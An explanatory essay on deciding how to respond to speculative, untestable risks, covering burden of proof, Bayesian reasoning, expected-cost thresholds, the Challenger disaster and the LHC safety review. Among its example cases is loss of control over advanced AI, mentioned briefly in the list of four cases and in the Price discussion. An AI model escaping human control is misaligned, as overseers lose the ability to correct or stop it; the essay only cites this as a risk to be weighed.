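# How to treat speculative risks that cannot yet be tested

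## The question and the terms it needs

A speculative risk scenario describes a way serious harm could happen for which there are no direct observations or accident records. Scientists and philosophers have proposed many such scenarios. A particle collider might set off a reaction that consumes the Earth. The world might be a computer simulation, and whoever runs it might switch it off. An advanced AI system might escape human control. Nobody can run a test that would settle whether these dangers are real, but people still have to decide how to respond. Postponing a collider's start, for example, is also a decision and has its own drawbacks.

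The decision can go wrong in two ways. A missed warning means setting aside a real danger, and a false alarm means acting on a danger that isn't real. Most ways of guarding against one error make the other more common, so people who think about risk disagree about what default attitude to take before anyone has studied a particular scenario closely. Some of that disagreement is substantive, but some arises because people use the words "untestable" and "reject" to mean several different things.

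### Three meanings of "untestable"

Strictly, a claim is untestable if no observation could ever count for or against it. One example is the hypothesis that we live in a simulation whose makers conceal it perfectly. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks people who raise the simulation hypothesis whether they mean a simulation we could learn about by examining the world or one that nobody could detect even in principle. If they mean the second, he offers to put it at number 4,385 on a list of worries.

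The hypothesis needs that extra clause about perfect concealment to be untestable in the strict sense. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) grants that simulators could easily keep us from finding out, but adds that they could also make a window appear in front of us with a message saying that we are simulated. Indirect evidence is possible too. In Bostrom's argument, the simulation hypothesis competes with two others, including the hypothesis that civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run such simulations. A discovery that made early extinction seem more likely would therefore make it less likely that we are simulated.

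More often, "untestable" means that no test exists yet. Nobody can check whether a given set of Mars rocks contains living organisms until the rocks are in a laboratory, but engineers have to design the container that brings them to Earth before then. Expert panels have judged the likelihood of a hazard from such samples to be extremely low, according to a NASA fact sheet (2022). Scientists are also still developing the tests. *Mars sample return campaign* (2026), written by a team that NASA and the European Space Agency assembled, proposes a three-step protocol for finding out whether returned samples hold microorganisms and whether these are, or recently were, alive.

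Some scenarios can be fully tested only by running the risk. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg discussed the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which calculations of the time put at about one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg wrote that measuring such a low rate directly would require building something like 1,000 reactors and operating them for 10,000 years. Over those ten million reactor-years, the experimenters should expect one catastrophe on average if the calculated rate were right. They would also have a better than one in three chance of seeing none, and would then still not know the rate with any precision.

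Weinberg coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of this sort, which are questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. A letter to the journal *Minerva* under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, welcomed the idea but objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that are unanswerable by nature with questions that are unanswerable at present. The distinction matters for policy because waiting and paying for research can help only with the second kind.

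There can also be evidence about a risk that cannot be fully tested. Weinberg's other main case was the genetic effect of weak radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, roughly the yearly exposure that regulators then allowed, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Confirming such a small effect directly would require about eight billion mice at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and 195 million even at 60 per cent. No one will run an experiment that large, but the high-dose results are still evidence about weak radiation. So are other experiments suggesting that the effect falls off faster than the dose, which would make the harm from weak radiation smaller than a proportional effect would imply.

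### Four questions inside the word "reject"

Someone who wants to reject a scenario may be answering any of four questions: how likely the scenario is to be true, whether it deserves anyone's research time and money, whether anyone should change a plan or pay for a precaution because of it, and which side has the burden of proof. The burden of proof is one side's duty to give reasons or lose the dispute. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has this burden.

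An answer to one of these does not settle the others. Scientific American reports that scientists already considered life on the Moon a remote possibility before the first Apollo mission, yet NASA quarantined the astronauts and their samples for 21 days after Apollos 11, 12 and 14. A mission planner in 1969 could consistently have disbelieved in lunar microbes, funded laboratory work to look for them, and quarantined the crew. The disbelief would have rested on what people knew about the Moon. The laboratory work made sense because the samples were coming back anyway and testing them could settle the matter with little extra effort. The quarantine made sense because three weeks of isolation was a minor burden compared with the harm an alien organism might do, even if the organism very probably did not exist. NASA dropped the quarantine from Apollo 15 onward, after analysis of the earlier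 samples had pointed to a lifeless Moon.

In the Apollo case, the burden of arguing fell in effect on whoever wanted the quarantine lifted, since it stayed in force until there was evidence against lunar life. Institutions differ in where they put this burden, even for the same danger. A physicist who submits a paper announcing a new way for reactors to fail has to persuade the journal's referees that it is real. A company that wanted to build a reactor in the United States in the early 1970s, as Weinberg describes the procedure, needed a licence from a board, which had to find reasonable assurance that the public would be safe. Doubt about whether a reactor could fail in the new way therefore counts against the scenario with the referees and against the reactor with the board.

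### Disbelief, suspension, acceptance and pursuit

Philosophers who study belief distinguish disbelieving a claim, which means holding that it is false, from suspending judgement, which means neither believing nor disbelieving it. Most take suspended judgement to be an attitude in its own right. McGrath observes in *Being Neutral* that a rock has no beliefs about any proposition, but a rock is not an agnostic. Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* that agnosticism requires a neutral or undecided attitude to the question as well as the absence of belief and disbelief. This distinction helps separate a committee that has studied a scenario and remains undecided from one that has never heard of it. Both lack a belief about the scenario, but only the first has taken a position.

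The remaining two attitudes come from the philosophy of science. To accept a claim is to treat it as established enough to build on. To pursue a hypothesis is to work on it without committing to its truth. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, use the philosopher Peter Achinstein's description of that work, which consists of formulating the hypothesis as precisely as possible, relating it to other hypotheses, drawing out its consequences and testing them. Achinstein's definition expressly leaves out the belief that the hypothesis is true, or even probable.

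A person cannot both disbelieve a claim and suspend judgement on it, but can pursue it in either case. Duerr and Fischer mention Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. The model deliberately distorts real cities so grossly that no one could accept it as true of them, yet researchers consider it well worth exploring. Analogies and rules of thumb are poor grounds for accepting a theory, but scientists use them all the time, and reasonably, to decide what to work on next. A criticism that rules out accepting a claim may therefore be only a weak reason against pursuing it.

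### Credence and Bayes' rule

Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and a prior is their credence before they get a given piece of evidence. Suspending judgement on a claim is different from giving it a credence of 0.5. A racegoer who knows nothing about the six horses in a race suspends judgement on whether each one will win, but can't give each a credence of 0.5, because only one horse will win and the six credences have to add up to 1.

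Bayes' rule describes how a credence should change with evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the credence that a claim is true divided by the credence that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose you wonder whether a neighbour has gone away for the week. You start with a credence of 0.2, which makes the odds 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. At noon you notice the morning paper still on the doorstep. You would expect to see that on perhaps 90% of days when the neighbour is away and 15% of days when they are at home. The evidence is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.15 = 6 times as probable if the neighbour is away as if they are at home. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 4 by 6 gives 6 to 4, a credence of 0.6. A friend who knows that the neighbour hardly ever travels, and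 who started at odds of 1 to 99, should move to 6 to 99 after seeing the same newspaper, a credence of a little under 0.06.

Under the rule, a claim is untestable in the strict sense if every possible piece of evidence is exactly as probable whether the claim is true or false. The ratio is then always 1, and the credence never moves from the prior. When a scenario is merely hard to test, the ratios may be close to 1 without equalling it, and evidence moves the credence slowly. The rule does not specify where the prior comes from. This hardly matters with newspapers and neighbours, since you and your friend will come to agree after a few more mornings, but when a scenario yields little evidence before the decision is due, two people who reason impeccably from different priors can remain far apart.

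### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists also distinguish decisions under risk, where the probabilities of the outcomes are known or knowable, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are not. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, takes these definitions from a 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa and illustrates them with a gambler and an explorer. The gambler, at a fair roulette wheel, decides under risk because anyone can calculate the chance of each number. The explorer, about to enter a jungle where nobody has set foot, decides under uncertainty. The jungle has tigers and poisonous snakes, but the explorer can only guess the chance of an attack, and there may be dangerous species that nobody knows to exist.

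The explorer can still write down a credence but has very little to base it on, while the gambler can base one on how the wheel is built. The positions below differ on whether that should change how one decides.

For an established technology, accident statistics can turn uncertainty into something like risk. Hansson gives the example of car airbags, whose failure rate can be estimated from past collisions as long as the design stays the same. A new technology has no such record, so analysts often try to calculate its accident rate by multiplying the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose an accident requires two safety valves to fail in the same year, and each fails in one year out of 500. The probability of an accident in a given year is one in 250,000 only if the failures are independent, but a careless maintenance crew or extreme heat could disable both valves together. The calculation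 also leaves out accidents that nobody has thought of. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo syndrome" for treating uncertainty as though the probabilities were known, as they are in a casino.

In everyday English, "risk" covers dangers with known or unknown probabilities, and it has the same broad meaning in the phrase "speculative risk scenario". Decision theorists use "risk" only when the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" when they are not. Almost all speculative risk scenarios involve uncertainty in this sense.

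### Four cases and four positions

Four cases recur in what follows.

- Polywater was a supposed new form of water which, a 1969 letter in *Nature* warned, might convert all the ordinary water on Earth; as Hansson recounts, it soon turned out not to exist.
- Particle colliders have prompted three fears, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg list in *Probing the Improbable* (2008): that a collision might make empty space itself decay, turn the Earth into "strange matter", or create a black hole that destroys it.
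- The termination of a simulation is the subject of Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, who argues that if our world is simulated, its operators might shut it down because we built simulations of our own, or because we ran experiments to find out.
- Loss of control over advanced AI means, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, caution that responsible research may be unable to test the most dangerous properties realistically.

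Writers on such cases have defended four default attitudes. Some reject a claim by default, setting it aside until its proponents have shown it to be true or likely. Others weigh it by the stakes, multiplying the probability of the harm by its size, so that a very unlikely catastrophe can still justify a large precaution. A third group reasons from possibilities, holding that the fact that something could happen is sometimes reason enough to act, even when nobody can put a probability on it. A fourth group treats a scenario as a guide to inquiry, making it precise and working out consequences that can be checked, while leaving open whether it is true.

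## The case for rejecting claims until they are shown

Most of us already reject some claims by default, such as a stranger's tip about tomorrow's lottery numbers. If governments and laboratories treated speculative risks the same way, they would carry on as planned until somebody produced good evidence of danger.

### The burden of proof in court and in argument

In *Where's The Evidence?*, the philosopher Michael Antony traces the burden of proof to classical Roman law. In court, a judge or a set of rules determines which side has the burden and what would meet it. Informal arguments have no judge, so the two sides can easily end up disputing which of them has the burden. Antony suggests that the best general rule may be that everyone in a serious discussion should support their own claims when asked.

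In *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, the philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) explain that courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person seems much less acceptable than letting a guilty one go. The burden of proof can also shift during a trial. In a murder case, the defence may only need to hint at self-defence, even on flimsy grounds, before the prosecution has to respond.

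An acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. A juror may think the defendant probably did it and still vote to acquit, because "probably" isn't enough to convict. The verdict determines only what the court will do with the defendant.

Pigliucci and Boudry distinguish two kinds of burden of proof. An evidential burden depends only on how plausible the competing claims are, while a prudential burden also depends on which mistake would do more harm. A chemist who only wants to know whether a food additive is harmful faces an evidential burden, but a public health agency asking the same question faces a prudential one, because approving a poisonous additive is worse than banning a harmless one.

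### Hume, Sagan and Hitchens

Outside the courts, the usual argument for rejection by default starts from probability. In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume argued that a wise person "proportions his belief to the evidence". We trust witnesses because, in our experience, they usually tell the truth. We also know from experience which events are rare, so when a witness reports something very unusual, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of such events. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself.

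Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence for an unlikely event must be. Suppose an event has a prior probability of one in a million. A witness would be certain to report it if it happened, but has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, through error or dishonesty, if it didn't. The report is then 1,000 times as probable if the event happened as if it didn't. This raises the event's probability to about one in a thousand, which is still very unlikely. The report would make the event more likely than not only if the chance of a false report were below about one in a million, so that a false report was less likely than the event itself.

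The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised a shorter version, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", in the 1979 book *Broca's Brain*. In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim has a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence is far more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Sagan gave no figure for how much evidence would be enough. But Sagan wrote in the preceding sentence that the extraordinary should certainly be pursued, so the Sagan standard limits what people should accept and leaves them free to investigate.

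In a Slate essay attacking the beatification of Mother Teresa, the journalist Christopher Hitchens (2003) set Sagan's maxim beside a blunter one: "what can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence". People now call this Hitchens's razor. Hitchens described both maxims as elementary rules of logic. Antony considers the burden of proof a rule of procedure for conducting an argument, and thinks treating it as a matter of logic is the worst mistake people make about it.

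The razor applies only to claims with no evidence, such as an invented story about simulators who hate cathedrals. The claim that weak radiation has genetic effects falls outside it, because high-dose experiments on mice are evidence for that claim. Most speculative risk scenarios that experts discuss have some argument or indirect evidence behind them, so the Sagan standard is the relevant test.

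Hume's argument gives only limited support to rejecting unprecedented dangers. He defends an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, since nothing in a warm climate resembles water suddenly turning solid. But he adds that the people of Sumatra, who have never seen water in a Russian winter, cannot reasonably be sure what it would do there. A new kind of collider or AI system is more like the Russian winter than like Hume's example of a miracle, a dead man coming back to life. It creates conditions that nobody has experienced, so experience of other conditions is a weaker guide to what will happen.

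Hume also allowed that testimony could in principle prove some violations of the course of nature. If writers in all languages agreed that the whole Earth had gone dark for eight days in January 1600, and travellers everywhere found the same tradition, he thought philosophers should accept the event and look for its cause. One reason he gave was that many analogies make the eventual "dissolution of nature" probable.

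### Clifford's rule

In *The Ethics of Belief*, the mathematician W. K. Clifford treated the demand for evidence as a moral duty. He presented the essay to the Metaphysical Society, a Victorian debating group, in 1876 and published a different version in 1877. Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876* reports that Matthew Arnold and others criticized the essay sharply, and that it helped prompt William James's reply, "The Will to Believe", twenty years later.

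Critics of alarmism could cite one of Clifford's two main examples. Some inhabitants of an island accuse the teachers of a minority religion of taking children from their families and hiding them. The accusers form a society, publish charges against prominent citizens and try to ruin them professionally. A commission finds the accused innocent, on evidence that the accusers could easily have obtained themselves. Clifford adds that the accusers would have been just as much at fault if a later inquiry had proved the charges true, because they had no right to believe them on the evidence they had.

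Clifford concludes that it is wrong, always and for everyone, "to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Besides the harm that one false belief can do, people who believe things carelessly lose the habit of testing them, and the people around them learn that nobody will check what they say. Someone who spreads an unsupported story about a coming disaster may therefore do lasting damage even if few people act on it.

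### Who has to show what

Pigliucci and Boudry reject the view, common among sceptics, that the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the positive claim, because anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one. "The container will leak" means the same as "the container will not hold". The rule is also wrong in some cases. Historians who say that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in concentration camps are making a positive claim, but the evidence is now so strong that the burden lies on anyone who denies it.

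Pigliucci and Boudry put the evidential burden on whoever defends the claim that is less plausible given what people already know. They would take this prior from the relevant scientific experts rather than let each side choose its own. For example, most astronomers think that life elsewhere in the universe is quite plausible but that a visit across interstellar distances is exceedingly improbable. The burden therefore falls on a ufologist who says that, after so many reported sightings, any unexplained light in the sky is probably an alien spacecraft. Where experts have no view, Pigliucci and Boudry suggest that the burden arguably falls on whoever makes the new or interesting claim.

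The burden of proof can shift as evidence comes in. Climate scientists once had to show that human activity was warming the planet. They did so, and the burden is now on those who deny it.

Pigliucci and Boudry also warn sceptics against two misuses. One is rejecting a claim automatically, which they would allow only if its prior is exactly zero, as with a logically incoherent claim. The other is setting a standard that no evidence could meet. A prior of zero does this, because multiplying odds of zero by any number still gives zero. Demanding the wrong kind of evidence can do it too. For example, if people accepted only a record of accidents as evidence that a collider could destroy the Earth, physicists could never provide it in time.

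Relying on experts works well for UFOs because astronomers know a lot about interstellar distances and largely agree about them. It works less well when a danger is so new that no established field covers it, or when the experts are divided, as AI researchers are about loss of control. The fallback rule then puts the burden of proof on the new claim, but a new technology usually brings two new claims, one that it is dangerous and one that it is safe.

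### The argument from endless scenarios

The best argument for rejection by default doesn't depend on how implausible any particular scenario is. It runs as follows.

1. Anyone can invent a disaster scenario at almost no cost, and there is no limit to how many people can invent.
2. Checking a scenario takes time, money and expert attention, all of which are limited.
3. Most invented scenarios are false.
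4. People therefore need a filter to decide which scenarios deserve a response.
5. Proof is the fairest filter, because it applies to everyone equally and puts the work on the person who raised the alarm.

The first claim is easy to confirm. Simulators might shut down our world because we run simulations, but they might equally do so because we stop running them or because we bore them. Pigliucci and Boudry call it a mug's game for sceptics to try to answer every such story. Believers can produce anomalies faster than anyone can explain them, and even determined investigators fail to identify up to 10 per cent of UFO reports. Each failure then seems to support the believers.

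Hume would add that without a filter the worst stories may spread the most, because people enjoy surprise and wonder and like to pass them on. He gives the example of provincial towns, where two young people of similar rank can't meet twice before the whole neighbourhood is saying they will marry. Stories about the end of the world are at least as enjoyable to tell, so they may spread in the same way.

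These are good reasons to filter scenarios, but proof is a poor filter because it usually comes from investigation, and nobody investigates a scenario that has already been rejected. Suppose, with invented figures, that people propose 1,000 scenarios, of which 10 are real, and that only one of the real ones can be proved before a decision is due. Requiring proof would keep that one and reject the other nine. A day's review by a competent scientist might keep nine of the real ones, along with 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. That would leave about 59 scenarios to study properly, which is manageable.

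The quick review is also fair, because reviewers can ask everyone the same questions, such as whether the scenario describes a mechanism, whether that mechanism fits known physics, and whether a cheap test could rule it out. Proponents still do most of the work, because they have to describe their scenario clearly enough for someone to review it in a day. It is still sensible to require proof, or something close to it, before accepting a scenario as established.

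### Thorstad and Chappell on implausible futures

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument about humanity's long-term future, criticizing claims such as the "time of perils" hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The hypothesis affects how much we gain by surviving this century. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent per century, humanity would last about five more centuries on average, but if it soon fell to a tiny level and stayed there, surviving this century could gain us millions of years.

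According to Thorstad, the versions of the hypothesis that support the largest estimates claim that the risk is now roughly 10 to 20 per cent per century, that it will drop by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad thinks that this combination is implausible from the start and that nobody has given enough evidence for it. Some writers nevertheless assign it a probability such as 1 per cent because they can't rule it out, and argue that 1 per cent is enough when so much is at stake. Thorstad calls this the nontrivial probability gambit.

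Thorstad has two main objections. The first is that the same argument could be made for any story. We can't strictly rule out that everyone in the future will spend their lives tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, but nobody would give that a probability of 1 per cent. The second is mathematical. If only one of a set of stories about the future can be true, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1 per cent or more. Anyone can think of far more than 100, so most strong claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, and a claim needs extensive argument to be an exception.

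The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the writers Thorstad criticises, objects that the essay in question was meant to show how unlikely hypotheses affect decisions, not to establish a particular probability. Chappell also disagrees with Thorstad about the burden of proof, because reasonable people differ about which claims are implausible to begin with. Thorstad, as Chappell reads him, assumes that humans could not settle other star systems within the next two thousand years, and Chappell considers that confidence a strong and implausible claim itself. If Thorstad can demand extensive argument from anyone with different priors, then Chappell can demand it from Thorstad. Chappell proposes instead that anyone who wants to change someone's mind should offer them an argument.

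Thorstad's mathematics is correct, but it applies only to stories that exclude one another, and many speculative dangers don't. A collider could be dangerous, Martian rocks could contain microbes and AI could escape human control, all in the same world, so the probabilities of these dangers can add up to more than 1. The amount of detail matters too. The carol story is very specific and hardly anyone would want it to happen, whereas "Extinction risk will be much lower in a thousand years than it is now" covers many possible futures, and people have an obvious motive to bring one of them about.

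It is also hard to get from four implausible claims to an extremely small probability without making some very confident judgements. If each of Thorstad's four claims has a 10 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is one in 10,000. To get down to one in a quadrillion, which Thorstad suggests may still be too high, each claim would need a chance of about one in 5,600 if the four chances were equal, and a person who gives odds like those needs reasons for them.

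Chappell's position also has a weakness. If nobody's priors are open to criticism, the ufologist's are as good as the astronomer's. Chappell doesn't go that far, and gives reasons why risk might fall. Humans might spread so far through space that no single disaster could reach them all, or safe advanced AI might make disasters easier to prevent than to cause. These are the kind of arguments Thorstad asks for, though they are short. They give some support to the claim that risk will fall, but much less to the claim that it will stay low for a billion years without exception.

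Thorstad is right that "you can't rule it out" does not support a figure of 1 per cent, and Chappell is right that a very low figure needs support too. So anyone who states a confident number for a speculative risk, whether high or low, has to justify it.

### Disbelieving a claim and declining to accept it

Rejection by default has a strong version, which is to disbelieve a claim until its proponents have shown it, and a weak version, which is only to avoid accepting it until then. Someone who follows the weak version may disbelieve an unproven scenario, suspend judgement or even think it fairly likely, as long as they don't treat it as established.

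Antony argues against a version of the strong rule from the philosophers Norwood Hanson and Michael Scriven, which holds that having no good reason to think something exists is itself a good reason to think it doesn't. Hanson's examples include the Loch Ness Monster and goblins. Antony argues that the rule leads to a contradiction when applied to earthworms. No strong evidence shows that earthworms are conscious, so by the rule we should believe that they aren't. But no strong evidence shows that the boundary between conscious and unconscious creatures lies above earthworms either, so by the rule we should also believe that it doesn't, which would make earthworms conscious.

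The same problem arises with risk. Suppose nobody has tested a new food additive, and there is no strong evidence that it is harmful or that it is safe. The strong rule requires us to disbelieve both claims, which is contradictory because an additive that isn't harmful is safe. The weak rule requires us only to accept neither, which is consistent and is what most people would want a food inspector to do.

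Disbelief in the Loch Ness Monster seems reasonable because people have searched the lake for a long time, and a large animal would probably have left clear traces. The more likely we would be to find evidence if a claim were true, the more its absence counts against the claim. The disbelief therefore rests on what we know about lakes and large animals, just as disbelief in alien visitors rests on what astronomers know about space. If we knew nothing relevant, we would have no reason to think the monster's supporters wrong, even if they failed to prove their case.

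Antony uses a similar argument against Hitchens's razor. If we can dismiss belief in God for lack of evidence, we can also dismiss the belief that there is no God, unless the atheist offers evidence for it. Antony also distinguishes having the burden of proof in an argument from having evidence for a belief. If someone who denies that electrons exist has the burden of proof and fails to meet it, everyone else still needs evidence to believe in electrons. Likewise, if critics fail to prove that a company's product is dangerous, the company may have won the argument, but it still needs evidence before it can reasonably believe that the product is safe.

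### The claim that something is safe

It is often easier to support the claim that something is safe than the claim that it is dangerous, because ordinary experience already provides some evidence of safety. Most bridges stay up and most ships arrive. People sometimes forget that this experience is evidence and conclude that claims of safety need none. The mistake does little harm with a familiar kind of bridge, but it can be serious when the design is new or there are particular reasons for doubt.

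Clifford's other main example is about such reasons for doubt. A shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in a ship that is old, not very well built and often in need of repairs. People have suggested that it may not be seaworthy. The owner considers an expensive overhaul, but reflects that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, trusts in Providence and dismisses any suspicion of the builders. By the time the ship sails, the owner sincerely believes it is sound. It sinks in mid-ocean, and the owner collects the insurance.

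Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths, and says the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The ship's many past voyages were some evidence that it was safe, but they had also worn it out, and an inspection would have been far more informative about this voyage. The owner stopped investigating because an inspection was expensive and the result might have been unwelcome.

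If people rejected only claims of danger by default, the shipowner would have done nothing wrong, because nobody had shown that the ship was unsound. Clifford's rule applies to every belief, so under it the shipowner's confidence was wrong for the same reason as the islanders' accusations. Before an inspection, neither the owner's belief that the ship was sound nor a doubter's certainty that it would sink would have been justified.

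Clifford imagines the shipowner objecting, "I am certain my ship is sound, but I will still have it examined." Clifford agrees that the examination is a duty whatever the owner believes, but doubts that someone already convinced can investigate as fairly as someone who is unsure. He also allows people to act without belief, so an owner can pay for an inspection without believing that the hull is rotten. It is often our duty, he writes, "to act upon probabilities" when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief, because we get better evidence by acting and watching what happens.

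The weak version of rejection by default survives these tests if it applies to claims of safety as well as claims of danger. A committee that follows it won't declare a speculative danger real without good evidence, or declare an activity safe merely because nobody has proved otherwise. The committee can still disbelieve a scenario when existing knowledge weighs heavily against it. The rule doesn't settle whether to go ahead in the meantime. Pigliucci and Boudry would decide that using the prudential burden, which takes account of how much harm each mistake would do. The shipowner likewise has to choose between sailing and paying for an overhaul before knowing whether the ship is sound.

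## The case for weighing small probabilities by the stakes

Even a modest chance of a shipwreck would have justified an overhaul for Clifford's shipowner, because a wreck would do far more harm than the expense of an overhaul. Many risk analysts would treat speculative dangers the same way, weighing the cost of a precaution against the size and likelihood of the harm it might prevent.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price hopes the title will become a slogan, like "correlation is not causation", that helps people notice when someone breaks the rule. Hospitals already follow this rule. In an example Price takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out to be fine, because missing a real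 heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

### When a precaution pays

How low the bar should be depends on the price of the precaution as well as the size of the harm. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain the rule for people who use weather forecasts. Suppose a fruit grower will lose an amount L if there is a frost, and can prevent the loss by spending C on heaters. If the probability of frost is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. The heaters cost C whether or not the frost comes. They are therefore worth buying when

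C < p × L, which is the same as p > C ÷ L

A precaution that costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion saves money on average if the probability of the loss is above one in 1,000 (10 million ÷ 10 billion). If the probability is one in 500, the expected loss is $20 million, so the precaution saves $10 million on average. If it is one in 5,000, the expected loss is only $2 million, and the precaution wastes $8 million on average. For a loss of $10 trillion, the threshold would fall to one in a million.

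Few precautions remove a danger completely. A precaution that removes a fraction r of the risk saves r × p × L on average, so the threshold rises to C ÷ (r × L). For example, a $10 million precaution that cuts the risk of a $10 billion disaster by a fifth is worth buying if the probability of the disaster without it is above one in 200.

A precaution can also create risks. Grounding aircraft, for example, puts more people on the roads. If a precaution adds a probability s of an equally bad disaster, it is worth taking only when (r × p − s) × L is greater than C. Someone who wants a precaution therefore has to show both that the danger might be real and that the precaution would probably reduce the danger on balance.

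With a threshold of one in 1,000, a person who is 99.5 per cent sure that a danger is unreal should still buy the precaution. Most precautions against unlikely disasters will turn out to have been unnecessary. Someone who acts only on dangers with a probability of one in 500 will see nothing happen 499 times out of 500, so a long run of false alarms is poor evidence that the person judged badly. But the run would look much the same if the true probabilities were one in 5,000 and every precaution had been a waste of money, so experience is slow to correct people who worry too much about rare disasters.

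### The two estimates for Challenger

Price's main example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which was lost shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 with its crew of seven. The O-rings, elastic seals in its booster rockets, failed because of cold weather. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned managers six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, but overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected.

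The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

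The decision can depend on which estimate is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delay would have cost $10 million and that losing the Shuttle and its crew counts as a loss of $10 billion. The threshold is again one in 1,000. The engineers' estimate is ten times the threshold, which favors delay, while the managers' is one-hundredth of it, which favors launching. Both estimates were for an ordinary flight, and the cold made this one more dangerous.

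The failure rate of earlier rockets gave the engineers' figure some support. Feynman noted that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Mature designs might fail less often, perhaps 1 time in 50, and special care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. The managers relied partly on the Shuttle's previous successes. But if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79 per cent chance that all 24 earlier Shuttle flights would succeed, so those successes were weak evidence for a much lower risk.

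Several of those flights had also shown warning signs. Hot gas had eroded some O-rings, in one case to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. A new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a retrospective NASA analysis, put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12 and found little improvement over the first 25 flights (cited in Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*). If that is right, the engineers' estimate was too low by a factor of about eight and the managers' by about 8,000.

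Price, writing partly in reply to a dismissive editorial in *Nature* about AI, admits that the two cases differ. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they expected to fail, and NASA had procedures for hearing them. An AI catastrophe could also kill billions of people rather than seven. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that threatens the whole species. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it leaves open what would count as one flight. A risk of one in 10 million per year is very different from the same risk each time a company releases a new AI system.

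### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists have tried to show that the risk from particle colliders is far lower than any of these figures. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, is the largest collider and smashes protons together at very high speeds. Before it started, CERN asked a group of physicists to review its safety. Their main argument, in Ellis, Giudice and colleagues' *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years.

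The group estimated that more than 30 billion trillion cosmic rays energetic enough to match an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to record about 100 million billion collisions over its lifetime. The Earth has therefore been through the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has been through about a billion.

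This argument has a gap, because a harmless cosmic-ray collision could have a dangerous counterpart at the LHC. When a cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, whatever they produce keeps moving at great speed and may pass through the Earth. Two protons that collide head-on in the LHC can produce something much slower, which the Earth's gravity might capture.

Ellis and colleagues closed the gap for black holes by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If cosmic rays made black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly, these stars should have been destroyed long ago, yet astronomers can see very old ones. The detailed calculations come from Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008).

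The argument about stars matters only if other parts of physics are wrong. Under the standard theory of gravity, the LHC can't make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, the collider might make tiny ones, but physicists expect these to evaporate almost immediately through Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed that process directly, so the physicists also considered what would happen if it didn't occur.

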